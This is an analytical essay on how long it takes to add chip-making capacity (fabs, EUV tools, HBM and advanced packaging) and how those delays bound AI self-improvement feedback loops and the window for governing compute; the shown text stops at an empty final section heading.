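# Chip factory lead times as a limit on AI hardware feedback and a window for governing compute

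## How AI progress could lead to more chips, and why the delay matters

AI systems run on specialised chips, and a handful of factories make nearly all of the advanced ones. These factories, called fabs, print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. A fab's lead time is the time from the decision to add capacity to the production of chips in volume, which takes years for an advanced fab. AI software improves much faster, since developers can train a better model in a few months. This difference in speed affects how quickly AI could improve itself and how long governments could steer AI by controlling the supply of chips.

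Even if AI systems could do all the desk work of the chip industry from tomorrow, including designing processors, researching finer manufacturing, planning a new fab and ordering its machines, the first chip from that fab would still be years away. Construction crews would have to put up the building, suppliers would have to deliver the machines, and engineers would then have to raise output and reduce the share of faulty chips, a stage the industry calls the ramp. An analyst asked C.C. Wei, head of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the dominant maker of advanced chips, about Terafab, Elon Musk's project to make his own chips. Wei replied that a new fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to ramp (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

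TSMC faces the same wait. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports that the company will build one more fab in Tainan, Taiwan, for its 3-nanometre process, with production to start in the first half of 2028. Wei announced the plan on 15 October 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). The gap of 15 to 20 months is shorter than Wei's rule of thumb, though work may have begun before the announcement.

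### What an AI chip consists of

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon, a processor and a set of memory stacks, joined in one package. A shortage of processors, memory, or packaging limits the number of finished chips.

The processor, or logic die, does the calculating. The four leading American designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Broadcom also designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). These companies mostly own no advanced fabs and rely on TSMC to make the wafers. Samsung and Intel are the only other leading-edge manufacturers, and Mint's *‘No more wafers’* puts TSMC's share of that manufacturing at more than 90 percent. All leading-edge fabs need EUV tools, which print the finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light. Only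 the Dutch company ASML makes them.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the data that the processor works on. Manufacturers stack several memory dies and place the stack right beside the processor, because large AI models need to move data between the two very quickly. Three firms make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from about half of the component cost of leading AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. The memory makers also depend in part on the same fabs as the chip designers, since TSMC lists the base dies of HBM stacks among the uses of its 3-nanometre lines.

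Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's main version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which connects them far more densely than ordinary packaging can. TSMC does roughly 90 percent of this work worldwide, according to a study of supply-chain chokepoints, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Intel is its main rival. TSMC has so far done all its advanced packaging in Asia, so even a chip made in its Arizona fabs must go to Taiwan before anyone can use it. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble the finished packages into servers.

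### Compute, and the difference between a stock and a flow

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The chip stock is the set of AI chips already in data centres, and the chip flow is the number of new ones that arrive each year. A new chip factory increases the flow, but the extra deliveries add to the stock only gradually. Suppose the stock is 10 million chips and the flow is 10 million a year. If a new factory adds one million chips a year, the stock after its first full year of production will be 21 million instead of 20 million, an increase of 5 percent from a factory that took years to build.

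Better software gets more out of the same hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of ability, so a method that halves the compute needed doubles efficiency. One of their measures is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They estimate that this time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

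Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adopts an Epoch AI estimate that it has grown about tenfold a year. The paper breaks this down into 4.2-fold growth in compute and threefold growth from better algorithms, though these multiply to about 12.6-fold. The software figure is less certain than the compute figure. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for the main training run of small models, to tenfold, for all the software involved.

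In the invented case above, a method that doubles software efficiency would double the effective compute of all ten million installed chips as soon as their owners adopted it, without anyone having to build anything.

### Three feedback loops and their delays

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs later become its inputs. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguish three loops through which AI could speed up its own development.

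In the software loop, AI improves AI algorithms, training data, and the enhancements developers add to a model after its main training run. The central example is the full automation of research and engineering at the leading AI companies. The main delay is training a new state-of-the-art model, which takes about three months. Fine-tuning and other work on a finished model take much less time.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the same number of fabs then makes better chips. Better manufacturing methods could also let those fabs make more chips. Automating all desk work would start this loop, which needs no new fabs. There is still a delay of many months, because manufacturers have to bring the new technology into their fabs and then make enough of the new chips to matter.

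Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate that printing time at about twelve months. A fab can start on a new design within weeks, but producing enough new chips to match the existing stock takes longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months. If the number of chips doubles at the same pace, the next twelve months bring as many chips as all the years before. Revenue is only a loose proxy for the number of chips, since prices also change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer figure for the growth of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year or a doubling every seven months, which by the same reasoning would cut the wait to about seven months. A developer could shorten it further by putting a larger share of new chips into its biggest training runs.

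In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by building and running more fabs. In the full version, they also mine and transport the raw materials. The additional chips train better AI, which designs better robots, which build more fabs. The loop is delayed because a new fab takes years to complete. Wei puts construction alone at two to three years, in which time a developer could complete eight to twelve three-month training runs, one after another.

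Davidson and colleagues concede that the division into three is somewhat arbitrary, and each of their loops contains quicker and slower kinds of work.

| Loop | Typical delay | Quicker parts | Slower parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months | Fine-tuning, prompt engineering, programs built around a finished model | Algorithms adapted to new hardware; data from physical experiments |
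| Chip technology | Many months | New processor designs, which fabs can often start printing at once | Better EUV tools, which ASML must build and chipmakers must fit into fabs; basic materials science |
| Chip production | Years | The final stage of putting a fab together | The whole chain of machines that make the machines that make EUV tools |

They think the quick parts of each loop contribute most of the progress, and that AI improved through those parts would find ways to shorten the rest, so they do not expect the slowest part to set the pace. The claim that AI would shorten the slower parts is a forecast about what future AI could do for construction and toolmaking. The longer the delay, the more the case for the whole scheme depends on that forecast.

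The feedback loops will probably start in order of their delays, with software first, chip research second and chip production last. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate the data needed to automate them. Chip research is harder to automate because its experiments are physical and much of its know-how passes from master to apprentice inside companies other than the AI companies. Chip production requires advanced robotics, where progress has been slow.

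From this order they derive three kinds of intelligence explosion, their term for very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself. A software explosion needs only the software loop, running on existing hardware. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs more factories as well. How likely each loop is to accelerate once it runs without human labour is a separate question from its delay, because even a quick loop can add less on each round than on the last.

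AI could also lead to more chips without automating any of the chip industry, because better AI earns more revenue, which companies can spend on compute. Cunningham and colleagues model this as an economic feedback loop, and they regard its small-scale version, in which a single AI company grows and buys more chips, as clearly under way. They leave the loop out when they fit their model to data, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. One buyer can pay to get ahead of another within weeks, but increasing supply for all buyers requires making more chips. At the groundbreaking of TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, as Mint reported, Wei told an audience that included the heads of AMD, Apple and Broadcom that he had no more wafers to share. He was joking, but AMD's chief executive asked him for more when she spoke on stage.

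### Takeoff, and what the delay leaves open

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The term implies no particular speed. According to the Alignment Forum's *intelligence explosion* entry, a "hard takeoff" is one in which the feedback produces a dramatic leap in ability very quickly. A takeoff that required several rounds of fab construction would take much longer.

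A feedback loop's generation time is how long one trip around the loop takes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of the most explosive cases, finds that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be very fast even if it doesn't.

Three questions depend on the delay. One is what would drive the first phase of a takeoff. If the software loop can keep accelerating on existing chips, AI could far surpass human ability before any fab ordered during the takeoff opens. If better algorithms require ever larger experiments, progress would slow to the rate at which new chips arrive. The dispute is largely over whether clever AI researchers can substitute for computing power in experiments.

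The developer with the best AI might gain hardware fastest, since it could earn more, outbid its rivals for chips and widen its lead with each round of purchases. But its advantage might be small, because its rivals order from the same few suppliers and a fab of its own would take as long to build as anyone else's. The outcome depends on how much of the existing chip supply one buyer can capture, and on whether better AI helps its owner add capacity sooner than others can.

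Compute governance means monitoring and influencing AI development through the computing power it requires. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases the case for it on several properties of compute. Large AI data centres are easy to detect, suppliers can withhold chips, which is impossible with a published algorithm, and regulators can measure computing power. The supply chain is also highly concentrated. Some of its steps are chokepoints, meaning that so few firms or countries control them that they can stop others by withholding access. EUV tools are the clearest example.

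Long factory lead times make a chokepoint strong, but they also limit what it can do. A country cut off from advanced chips needs years to build its own supply, which gives those who control the chokepoint time to act. But refusing to sell new chips does not remove the ones already delivered, and better software keeps raising their effective compute. The governance window is the period in which control of the chip supply can still change who builds advanced AI and how fast. Its length depends on how soon others can build substitutes for the withheld supply, and on how far AI can advance in the meantime on chips developers already own.

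## How long it takes to add chip-making capacity

Wei's estimates of two to three years to build a factory and one to two years to ramp up production add up to three to five years. In TSMC's transcript of the April 2026 call, he gives the building time three times, first to explain why supply would stay very tight in 2027 and then in his answers about competitors. He did not say whether the building time includes finding a site, or when building ends and ramping begins. His estimate is a rule of thumb, so the dates of TSMC's current projects are a better guide to the individual stages.

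In July Wei gave a longer figure of five to seven years (*Q2 2026* call, below), but that included developing a new manufacturing process called A14, building capacity for it and ramping it up. A company with a working process can skip the development, but a newcomer such as Terafab can do so only if an established chipmaker brings its own process. In October Wei said that TSMC and Terafab were discussing cooperation and that TSMC should run any joint fab, according to Focus Taiwan.

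### Site and permits

Before it starts building, a chipmaker has to believe that the demand is real. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that his customers all give him honest forecasts, but that the forecasts are not true when he adds them together. TSMC therefore checks the progress of the data centres, down to the racks, before it commits money. It also used to add no capacity to a process that had reached its planned size. It departed from that practice when it planned three new 3-nanometre fabs, more than three years after 3-nanometre production began. Wei's figures for building and ramping do not include the time TSMC takes to decide.

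TSMC's next 2-nanometre fab in Tainan shows how quickly a chipmaker can get land and permits in a city that has prepared for them. According to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *南科整地 迎台積2奈米廠*, TSMC told the city in late November 2025 that it needed land, and by March 2026 the city had the land and was waiting for TSMC to confirm. The environmental review ran at the same time. TSMC's proposal went online on 12 February for a 20-day notice period, and the review committee was due to meet on 26 March, according to *TSMC aims to complete new Tainan fab in 2028 amid AI-driven expansion* (Chang and Kao, 2026). TSMC acquired rights to the land only in June, when the two sides signed a 50-year contract, and it had started building by October.

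The stage took between six and eleven months. The city had a head start because it had begun buying out the landowners before TSMC asked for a plot.

### Building and cleanroom

A very large fab has about 40,000 square metres of cleanroom, the filtered space where the machines stand, and takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour to build. Semiconductor Digest took these figures from a talk by Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. The building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of a total cost above $20 billion.

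TSMC's A14 plant in Taichung has the most detailed public schedule. Contractors began driving foundation piles in early November 2025, according to UDN's *台積電中科1.4奈米建廠 進度超預期*. By the middle of 2026 they were erecting the steel frames of the first two of four fab buildings, and the first building could be finished before April 2027, about 17 months after piling began, according to UDN's *台積中科1.4奈米 進度超前*. Suppliers expect trial production in the third quarter of 2027 and volume production in the middle or second half of 2028. These forecasts may prove optimistic, because they are for a project that the science park's director describes as far ahead of plan.

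### Tools, qualification and ramp

A large fab holds about 2,000 machines, each with an average of 50 connections for process materials and utilities. Chipmakers order the machines that take longest to deliver long before the building is ready, and they keep installing others while the first production lines run test wafers. At TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, equipment installation and mass production are both due to begin in 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026). The plant is modest, with a planned output of 15,000 wafers a month.

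The second Arizona fab has taken longer on the same steps. TSMC had finished construction by mid-April 2026. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that in October the company was still installing equipment, with production due in the third quarter of 2027. Volume production is therefore due at least 15 months after the building was finished, and the Taichung schedule implies about the same gap.

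Part of that time is spent on qualification, when engineers run trial wafers until the new lines match the required process and customers confirm that the chips work. The fab then ramps up production. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered high-volume manufacturing in the last quarter of 2025 but brought in only 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The 3-nanometre process, which began its ramp in late 2022, brought in 30 percent in that quarter. Revenue trails the start of production by months, and TSMC is still opening new fabs for both processes, so these shares reflect the growth of a whole process rather than the ramp of a single fab. A fab that copies a mature process from a neighbouring building should ramp faster, perhaps nearer to the one-year end of Wei's range.

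| Stage | Time | Basis | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 6 to 11 months | Tainan 2 nm fab, from request for land to start of building | Environmental review ran while the city prepared the land |
| Building and cleanroom | About 17 months | Taichung, first pile to first finished building | Chipmaker orders tools during this stage or before it |
| Tool installation | Several months to more than a year | Kumamoto and Arizona | Continues while the first lines run trial wafers |
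| Qualification | About 9 to 17 months | Taichung, trial production to volume production | Overlaps with installation of the remaining tools |
| Ramp | 12 to 24 months | Wei's estimate | Starts once the first lines qualify |

In Taichung, getting from the first pile to the first trial wafer should take 20 to 23 months. Adding the land stage from Tainan brings the total to 26 to 34 months. This fits Wei's two to three years if he counts from the request for land to trial production. Volume production would come later, in the period he calls the ramp. The Taichung dates may overstate the wait for an ordinary expansion, because A14 will not be ready for volume production until 2028.

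### Taiwan, Europe and the United States

Blaschitz said that a fab takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, from permitting and design until wafer production can start. For Taiwan he gave only one example, a very large fab that took about 20 months and belonged to an American company he declined to name. That was a quick project, since TSMC's builders in Taichung, who are ahead of schedule, need about as long counting only from the first foundation pile.

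He attributed the difference to experience, because Taiwanese contractors build fabs all the time and can work from drawings with half the detail that Western crews need. Building in the West also costs about twice as much, though the machines cost about the same everywhere.

Arizona offers some support for this. TSMC had planned to start production at its second fab there in 2028, then moved the date to the second half of 2027 and most recently to the third quarter of that year. In April Wei said the company had learned a lot in Arizona and was more confident than a year earlier. But the schedule has moved up only by months, and TSMC has given no firm dates for the extra $100 billion of Arizona fabs it announced in July. Wei said their schedule would depend on the market.

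The new 3-nanometre fab in Tainan is harder to explain. The 15 to 20 months from its announcement in October 2026 to the start of production are less than Taichung needs to get from its first pile to a trial wafer. TSMC may have already prepared the site, but neither the company nor the city has confirmed this. UDN's *台積電宣布台南蓋新廠 南市府:協助用水供電設施加快行政程序* (2026) reports that after the announcement the city promised to help with water and power and to speed up the paperwork for construction, so some approvals were probably still outstanding.

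The most likely explanation for the speed is that TSMC will use a plot or building it already holds in the science park. The land that the city had just handed over is for a separate 2-nanometre fab, which TSMC expects to complete only in 2028. The company has finished 20 wafer and packaging plants in Tainan. Another 3-nanometre fab there should open in the first half of 2027, and the new one can use the same engineers, process and suppliers. If TSMC does use a site it already holds, the 15 to 20 months cover only the time from the announcement, and the real lead time began earlier.

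### The queue for EUV tools

A buyer waits more than a year for an EUV tool, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML's own assembly and testing, which until recently took about 22 weeks, account for less than half of that. Chief financial officer Roger Dassen said in July 2026 that the company was working to cut this time to 15 or 16 weeks. ASML planned to make about 65 of its standard EUV tools in 2026 and raise capacity by 30 percent for 2027, and it was studying a further 30 percent increase for 2028. The plan for 2026 looks realistic, since ASML sold 17 EUV systems in the third quarter, a yearly pace of 68, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

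Faster assembly lets ASML start the next tool sooner in the same clean-room space. If assembly took 15 or 16 weeks instead of 22, each assembly bay could produce 38 to 47 percent more tools a year. That would be more than enough for the 2027 increase if ASML's suppliers can provide enough parts. Faster assembly helps customers placing new orders much less, because ASML had almost no EUV slots left for 2027 by July and had already taken a substantial number of orders for 2028. An EUV tool ordered in December 2026 would probably arrive in 2028 at the earliest, unless the buyer had reserved a slot.

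People in the industry disagree about how tight this limit is. TNW concludes that ASML's shipments ultimately set the pace at which companies can build AI data centres. One day after Dassen spoke, TSMC's finance chief Wendell Huang said he foresaw no bottleneck to TSMC's expansion, because the company prepares capacity with its toolmakers well in advance. But Huang was talking about plans TSMC had already made, so his remark does not show that ASML could fill a large extra order on top of them. By October, ASML expected demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and some customers were asking about tools for 2030.

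Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that about 3.5 EUV tools running for a year print enough AI chips to fill one gigawatt of data centres. The industry often measures compute by the electricity it draws, and a gigawatt is roughly what one large nuclear reactor supplies.

If every EUV tool went to AI, the 65 tools of 2026 would let fabs make about 19 more gigawatts of AI chips each year. If the number of new tools then rose 30 percent a year, 2027 would add about 85 tools, or 24 gigawatts, and 2028 about 110 tools, or 31 gigawatts. Because the tools last for many years, all three years' tools could eventually run at once and produce about 74 gigawatts of chips a year.

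A company that wanted 10 gigawatts of new chips a year for itself would need 35 tools, more than half of ASML's output for 2026. At the third quarter's average price of about €240 million, they would cost €8.4 billion, which the largest technology companies could easily pay. But other chipmakers have already booked most of ASML's tools.

The true figures for AI will be lower, since phones, PCs and other products also need chips made with EUV. Patel's ratio depends on how many layers of a chip need EUV, how many wafers a tool prints per hour, what share of chips work, and how much power each one draws, all of which change from one chip generation to the next. The calculation leaves out upgrades to tools that fabs already own.

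### Memory fabs

Memory makers wait in the same queue for ASML's equipment. They provided 46 percent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and ASML expects its memory-related sales to grow by about 75 percent over the year. *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that SK Hynix and Micron have said the memory shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030.

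Those dates are plausible. If memory fabs take as long as Wei says logic fabs do, a memory fab ordered in 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031. For the shortage to end in 2028, most of the relief would have to come from fabs already under construction or from weaker demand. But SK Hynix and Micron have a reason to predict a long shortage, because customers who fear one will sign longer contracts at higher prices. In July, Wei mentioned a memory company's 86 percent gross margin, compared with about 68 percent at TSMC.

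With margins like that, memory makers have the money to expand. Van Gerven suggests that past booms and busts have made chipmakers cautious, and he quotes Elon Musk's complaint that Samsung, TSMC and Micron are only comfortable expanding at a certain rate. At the height of the Covid boom, ASML could meet only about half of demand, so it prepared an expansion that it could activate later. That expansion is now raising its output. Part of the lead time for new capacity therefore depends on how much companies choose to build before demand is certain, and a chipmaker that accepted more risk could respond faster to the next surge.

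### From wafer to finished chip

Even a working fab takes months to produce finished chips. A leading-edge logic wafer spends about 16 weeks in the fab while machines build up its circuits layer by layer, and advanced packaging takes about 8 more. An AI chip therefore leaves the packaging plant around 24 weeks, or five and a half months, after work on its wafer starts. The same delay applies to orders at existing fabs with spare capacity.

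The 8 weeks don't include any wait for a packaging line. In July, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

The table below applies these figures to capacity that a company orders in mid-December 2026. It allows 24 weeks from the start of production to the first finished chips and 12 to 24 months to full output.

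| Route | Production starts | First finished AI chips | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, on the schedule of the new Tainan 3 nm fab (15 to 20 months) | March to August 2028 | August 2028 to January 2029 | March 2029 to August 2030 |
| Wei's rule of thumb (two to three years) | December 2028 to December 2029 | June 2029 to June 2030 | December 2029 to December 2031 |
| Europe, on Exyte's figure (34 months) | October 2029 | April 2030 | October 2030 to October 2031 |
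| United States, on Exyte's figure (38 months) | February 2030 | August 2030 | February 2031 to February 2032 |

The European and American dates for finished chips are the earliest possible, because Exyte counts only the time until wafer production can start, and qualification could add most of a year. Only a chipmaker with a prepared site and reserved tools could follow the Tainan schedule. To start production in March 2028, it would have to install its EUV tools during 2027, and ASML had sold nearly all of its 2027 output by July 2026.

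## Getting more AI chips out of existing factories

A chipmaker that orders a new fab in December 2026 will ship its first finished AI chips in August 2028 at the earliest. Until then, growth in AI chip output has to come from fabs already running or under construction. AI chip designers can buy wafers that would otherwise go into phones and PCs. Chipmakers can also convert older lines, push more wafers through their EUV tools and add packaging lines. The possible gain depends on how much of today's output already goes into AI chips.

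### What AI chips used in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers, those made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took much of the rest.

To get these shares, Epoch AI estimated each company's chip sales from its revenue and added the chips that Nvidia and AMD had in stock or in production. It converted the chips into components using the size of each processor, the fraction of processors that work, the number of packages that fit on a wafer and the memory in each chip. It then divided the total for each component by world supply. It estimated the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price. For packaging, it used analysts' figures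 for TSMC's capacity at each year-end and assumed steady growth in between. For memory, it used Micron's estimate of the HBM market, about $35 billion in 2025.

Companies disclose few of these inputs, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It picked a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculated the shares, and repeated this 10,000 times. Epoch AI reports the median and the range that contains 90 percent of the results.

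The simulation can't correct for wrong input ranges. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the estimates rely on analysts' figures, and an error in those would shift every designer's packaging share in the same direction. Epoch AI did not count Google's and Amazon's inventories, so its estimates of their use are probably too low. It also left out Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese designers.

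The memory share needs the most careful interpretation, because Epoch AI compares the memory that the four companies bought with the memory that all suppliers sold. Nearly all HBM goes into AI chips, so this share would be high even during a glut. The fact that all three suppliers had effectively sold out is better evidence of a shortage. The packaging share is a better measure of scarcity because it compares use with capacity.

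Epoch AI's explorer, launched in May 2026, gives a lower packaging share of 80 to 85 percent, which describes the period after TSMC had expanded. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025, between 83 and 86 percent in the other three, and 87 percent for the whole year. The rest of the gap comes mainly from supply figures that cover different dates. The estimate of more than 90 percent uses capacity from about November 2024 to November 2025, some 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers. The explorer uses calendar year 2025, when capacity was larger, and its shares imply a total of about 640,000. If the four designers used 87 percent of that, or 557,000 wafers, they used 89 to 96 percent of the smaller total. The difference in dates also explains why the explorer's logic share for 2025 is about 10 percent instead of 12.

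The table shows how many more AI chips the four designers could have made in 2025 if they had taken the entire supply of one component and had enough of the other two.

| Component | Share the four designers used | AI chips possible with the entire supply |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 10 to 12 percent | 8 to 10 times as many |
| Advanced packaging | 87 to more than 90 percent | At most 15 percent more |
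| HBM | About 90 percent or more | About 11 percent more |

If the four companies had bought every advanced wafer in the world, they could have made at least eight times as many processors. But they would have run out of memory and packaging after making 11 to 15 percent more chips. Even that increase is optimistic, since some of the remaining memory and packaging went to other AI companies.

### Buying wafers from phone and PC makers

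The quickest way to make more AI chips is to use lines that now make phone and PC chips. The same 3-nanometre fabs make both kinds of chip, so TSMC can give the next wafer to another customer with a finished design. The AI chip comes out about 24 weeks later, the usual time for manufacturing and packaging.

SemiAnalysis calculates that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 3-nanometre phone wafers to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips (The Decoder, *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*). Rising memory prices have already weakened demand for phones, so AI chip designers can get some of these wafers without outbidding phone makers.

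Those Rubin processors would also need about 200 million gigabytes of memory if each carried 288 gigabytes, as Nvidia's B300 does. At $12 to $15 a gigabyte, Epoch AI's price range for an older type of HBM, the memory would cost $2.4 billion to $3 billion. That is about 25 percent of all HBM sales in the last quarter of 2025, when the four designers were already taking 97 percent.

TSMC does not allocate wafers by price alone. Wei said on the company's July call that it does not suddenly charge customers four or five times as much, because they could not survive it. In April he said it does not favour some customers over others when capacity is tight. TSMC can still charge more, and TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports an expected 15 percent rise in 3-nanometre prices in the second half of 2026. But because TSMC plans capacity with its customers years ahead, it will reallocate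 wafers between them more slowly than an auction would.

By the autumn of 2026, phone makers had not given up much of TSMC's capacity to AI chips, at least measured in dollars. TSMC's revenue from phone chips fell 4 percent in the second quarter and rose 10 percent in the third, according to its October call. Its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 46 percent over the same six months. Most of the growth in AI chips therefore came from extra output and higher prices. However, new phones usually lift sales in the third quarter, and these totals cover all processes, so phone makers may have lost 3-nanometre wafers while buying more 2-nanometre ones.

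SemiAnalysis expects a much bigger shift in 2027, with AI's share of 3-nanometre output rising from just under 60 percent in 2026 to 86 percent. If total output stayed the same, AI companies would get about 43 percent more wafers. Taking the remaining 14 percent of output after that would give them only another 16 percent.

### Converting 5-nanometre lines

TSMC is also moving machines from its 5-nanometre lines in Tainan to 3-nanometre production. This avoids the wait for a new building and at least some new tools. Evertiq describes the move as a way to meet demand until TSMC's new 3-nanometre fabs open.

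TSMC can also free up capacity by having its 7-nanometre, 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre fabs support one another. SemiAnalysis reports that some fabs now process individual layers of 3-nanometre chips for other fabs, which is why 3-nanometre lines are expected to run at more than 100 percent of their capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC also plans to close two old fabs that work with smaller wafers and use the space to support leading-edge production.

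Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC shipped about 133,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the last quarter of 2025. TechNode puts monthly capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 in the second quarter of 2026, which is 20 to 31 percent more. None of the three extra 3-nanometre fabs that TSMC had planned by April had opened. The comparison is rough because one figure counts shipments and the other counts capacity. TSMC does not publish how much of the increase came from conversion.

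AI companies also lose capacity for current chips when 5-nanometre lines are converted to make the next generation, because Nvidia's Blackwell processors and Amazon's Trainium2 use processes from the 5-nanometre family. AI companies gain most when the lost wafers would have gone to customers outside AI.

So far the loss seems small. The 5-nanometre share of TSMC's wafer revenue fell from 36 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 28 percent in the third, but total revenue grew by 30 percent, so 5-nanometre revenue barely changed. The number of wafers may still have fallen, with higher prices making up the difference.

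### Raising the output of installed EUV tools

An EUV tool prints a layer by shining light on the wafer until its coating has absorbed enough energy. A stronger light source shortens each exposure, so the tool can print more wafers an hour. If ASML can fit stronger sources to machines that chipmakers already own, the upgraded fabs could produce more without waiting for new tools.

Figures for new machines give some idea of the gain. Malik's *The Future Of EUV* compares two versions of ASML's High-NA tool, a newer type of EUV machine that prints finer patterns. The older version handles 110 wafers an hour and the newer one 175, which Malik links to a 1,000-watt light source. That is a 59 percent increase, but the two machines may differ in other ways. TSMC does not plan to use High-NA tools until 2030, so its gains before then would have to come from upgrading its standard EUV tools.

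An upgraded tool would probably gain less, because it also spends time moving and aligning wafers. If exposure takes up half the time a wafer spends in the tool, light that is 60 percent stronger would raise output by about 23 percent. The other machines in the fab would need to keep up, and many of them are also running close to their limits. Chipmakers can also run the tools for more hours, but Malik notes that this helps only up to a point.

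If chipmakers ran 300 EUV tools (a round number for illustration), a 10 percent improvement in output would add as much capacity as 30 new tools. ASML planned to make only a little over twice that many in 2026.

### Adding packaging lines

Adding packaging lines takes longer than the other routes, but TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity far faster than it can build a fab. According to the analysts whose figures Epoch AI uses, CoWoS capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. They expect 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. If capacity grows steadily through 2026, TSMC could package about a million wafers that year, nearly 60 percent more than in 2025.

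The number of finished chips may grow more slowly because packages are getting bigger. TSMC already makes packages five times the largest area that a lithography tool can print in one exposure, and it is developing packages nine and fourteen times that area. Fewer of the larger packages fit on each packaging wafer, though each contains more computing power.

Other equipment can also hold up this stage. In July Wei said that some customers' products needed more testing than before and that testers had become scarce. TSMC therefore shifts money between wafer production, packaging and testing as shortages appear. About 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 budget goes to packaging, testing, mask making and similar work. Customers who can't get a CoWoS slot may turn to Intel's packaging, but they would still need HBM.

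### How the tightest constraint moved

Packaging limited AI chip output at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, when the four designers used 98 to 99 percent of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then added lines faster than the designers could fill them, and memory became the tighter limit. The designers' share of high-bandwidth memory rose from 64–68 percent in 2024 to 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

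Part of that rise came from export controls, which restricted HBM sales to China from December 2024 and left more for American buyers. Another part came from the B300, which carries more than twice as much memory as Nvidia's earlier H200. HBM sales still roughly doubled in value, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

Memory makers can get more HBM from their existing fabs by making less ordinary memory, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity. The Decoder reports that this could rise to nearly four times with the next generation, HBM4. The reduced supply of ordinary memory makes phones and PCs more expensive, which is one reason phone makers need fewer logic wafers. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new lines and EUV tools.

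In 2026 logic wafers also ran short. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD combined. In 2026 all four began moving their main AI chips to 3 nanometres, which explains how AI could take more than half of 3-nanometre output within a year. TSMC's managers were already calling wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI in January 2026, ahead of electricity, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. When an analyst asked in July whether demand for the most advanced wafers exceeded supply by more than 30 to 50 percent, Wei said only that the gap was very big.

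*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported, citing supply-chain sources, that TSMC was short of 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS packaging capacity by mid-September. In October, TSMC's finance chief said demand for CoWoS remained strong (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*).

The 3-nanometre lines have therefore become a limit, but it is unclear whether they are now the tightest one, because Epoch AI's component shares stop at the end of 2025 and TSMC's managers talk about their own company's capacity. Logic, memory and packaging are all in short supply, so expanding just one of them adds few finished chips.

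### How much growth these routes allow

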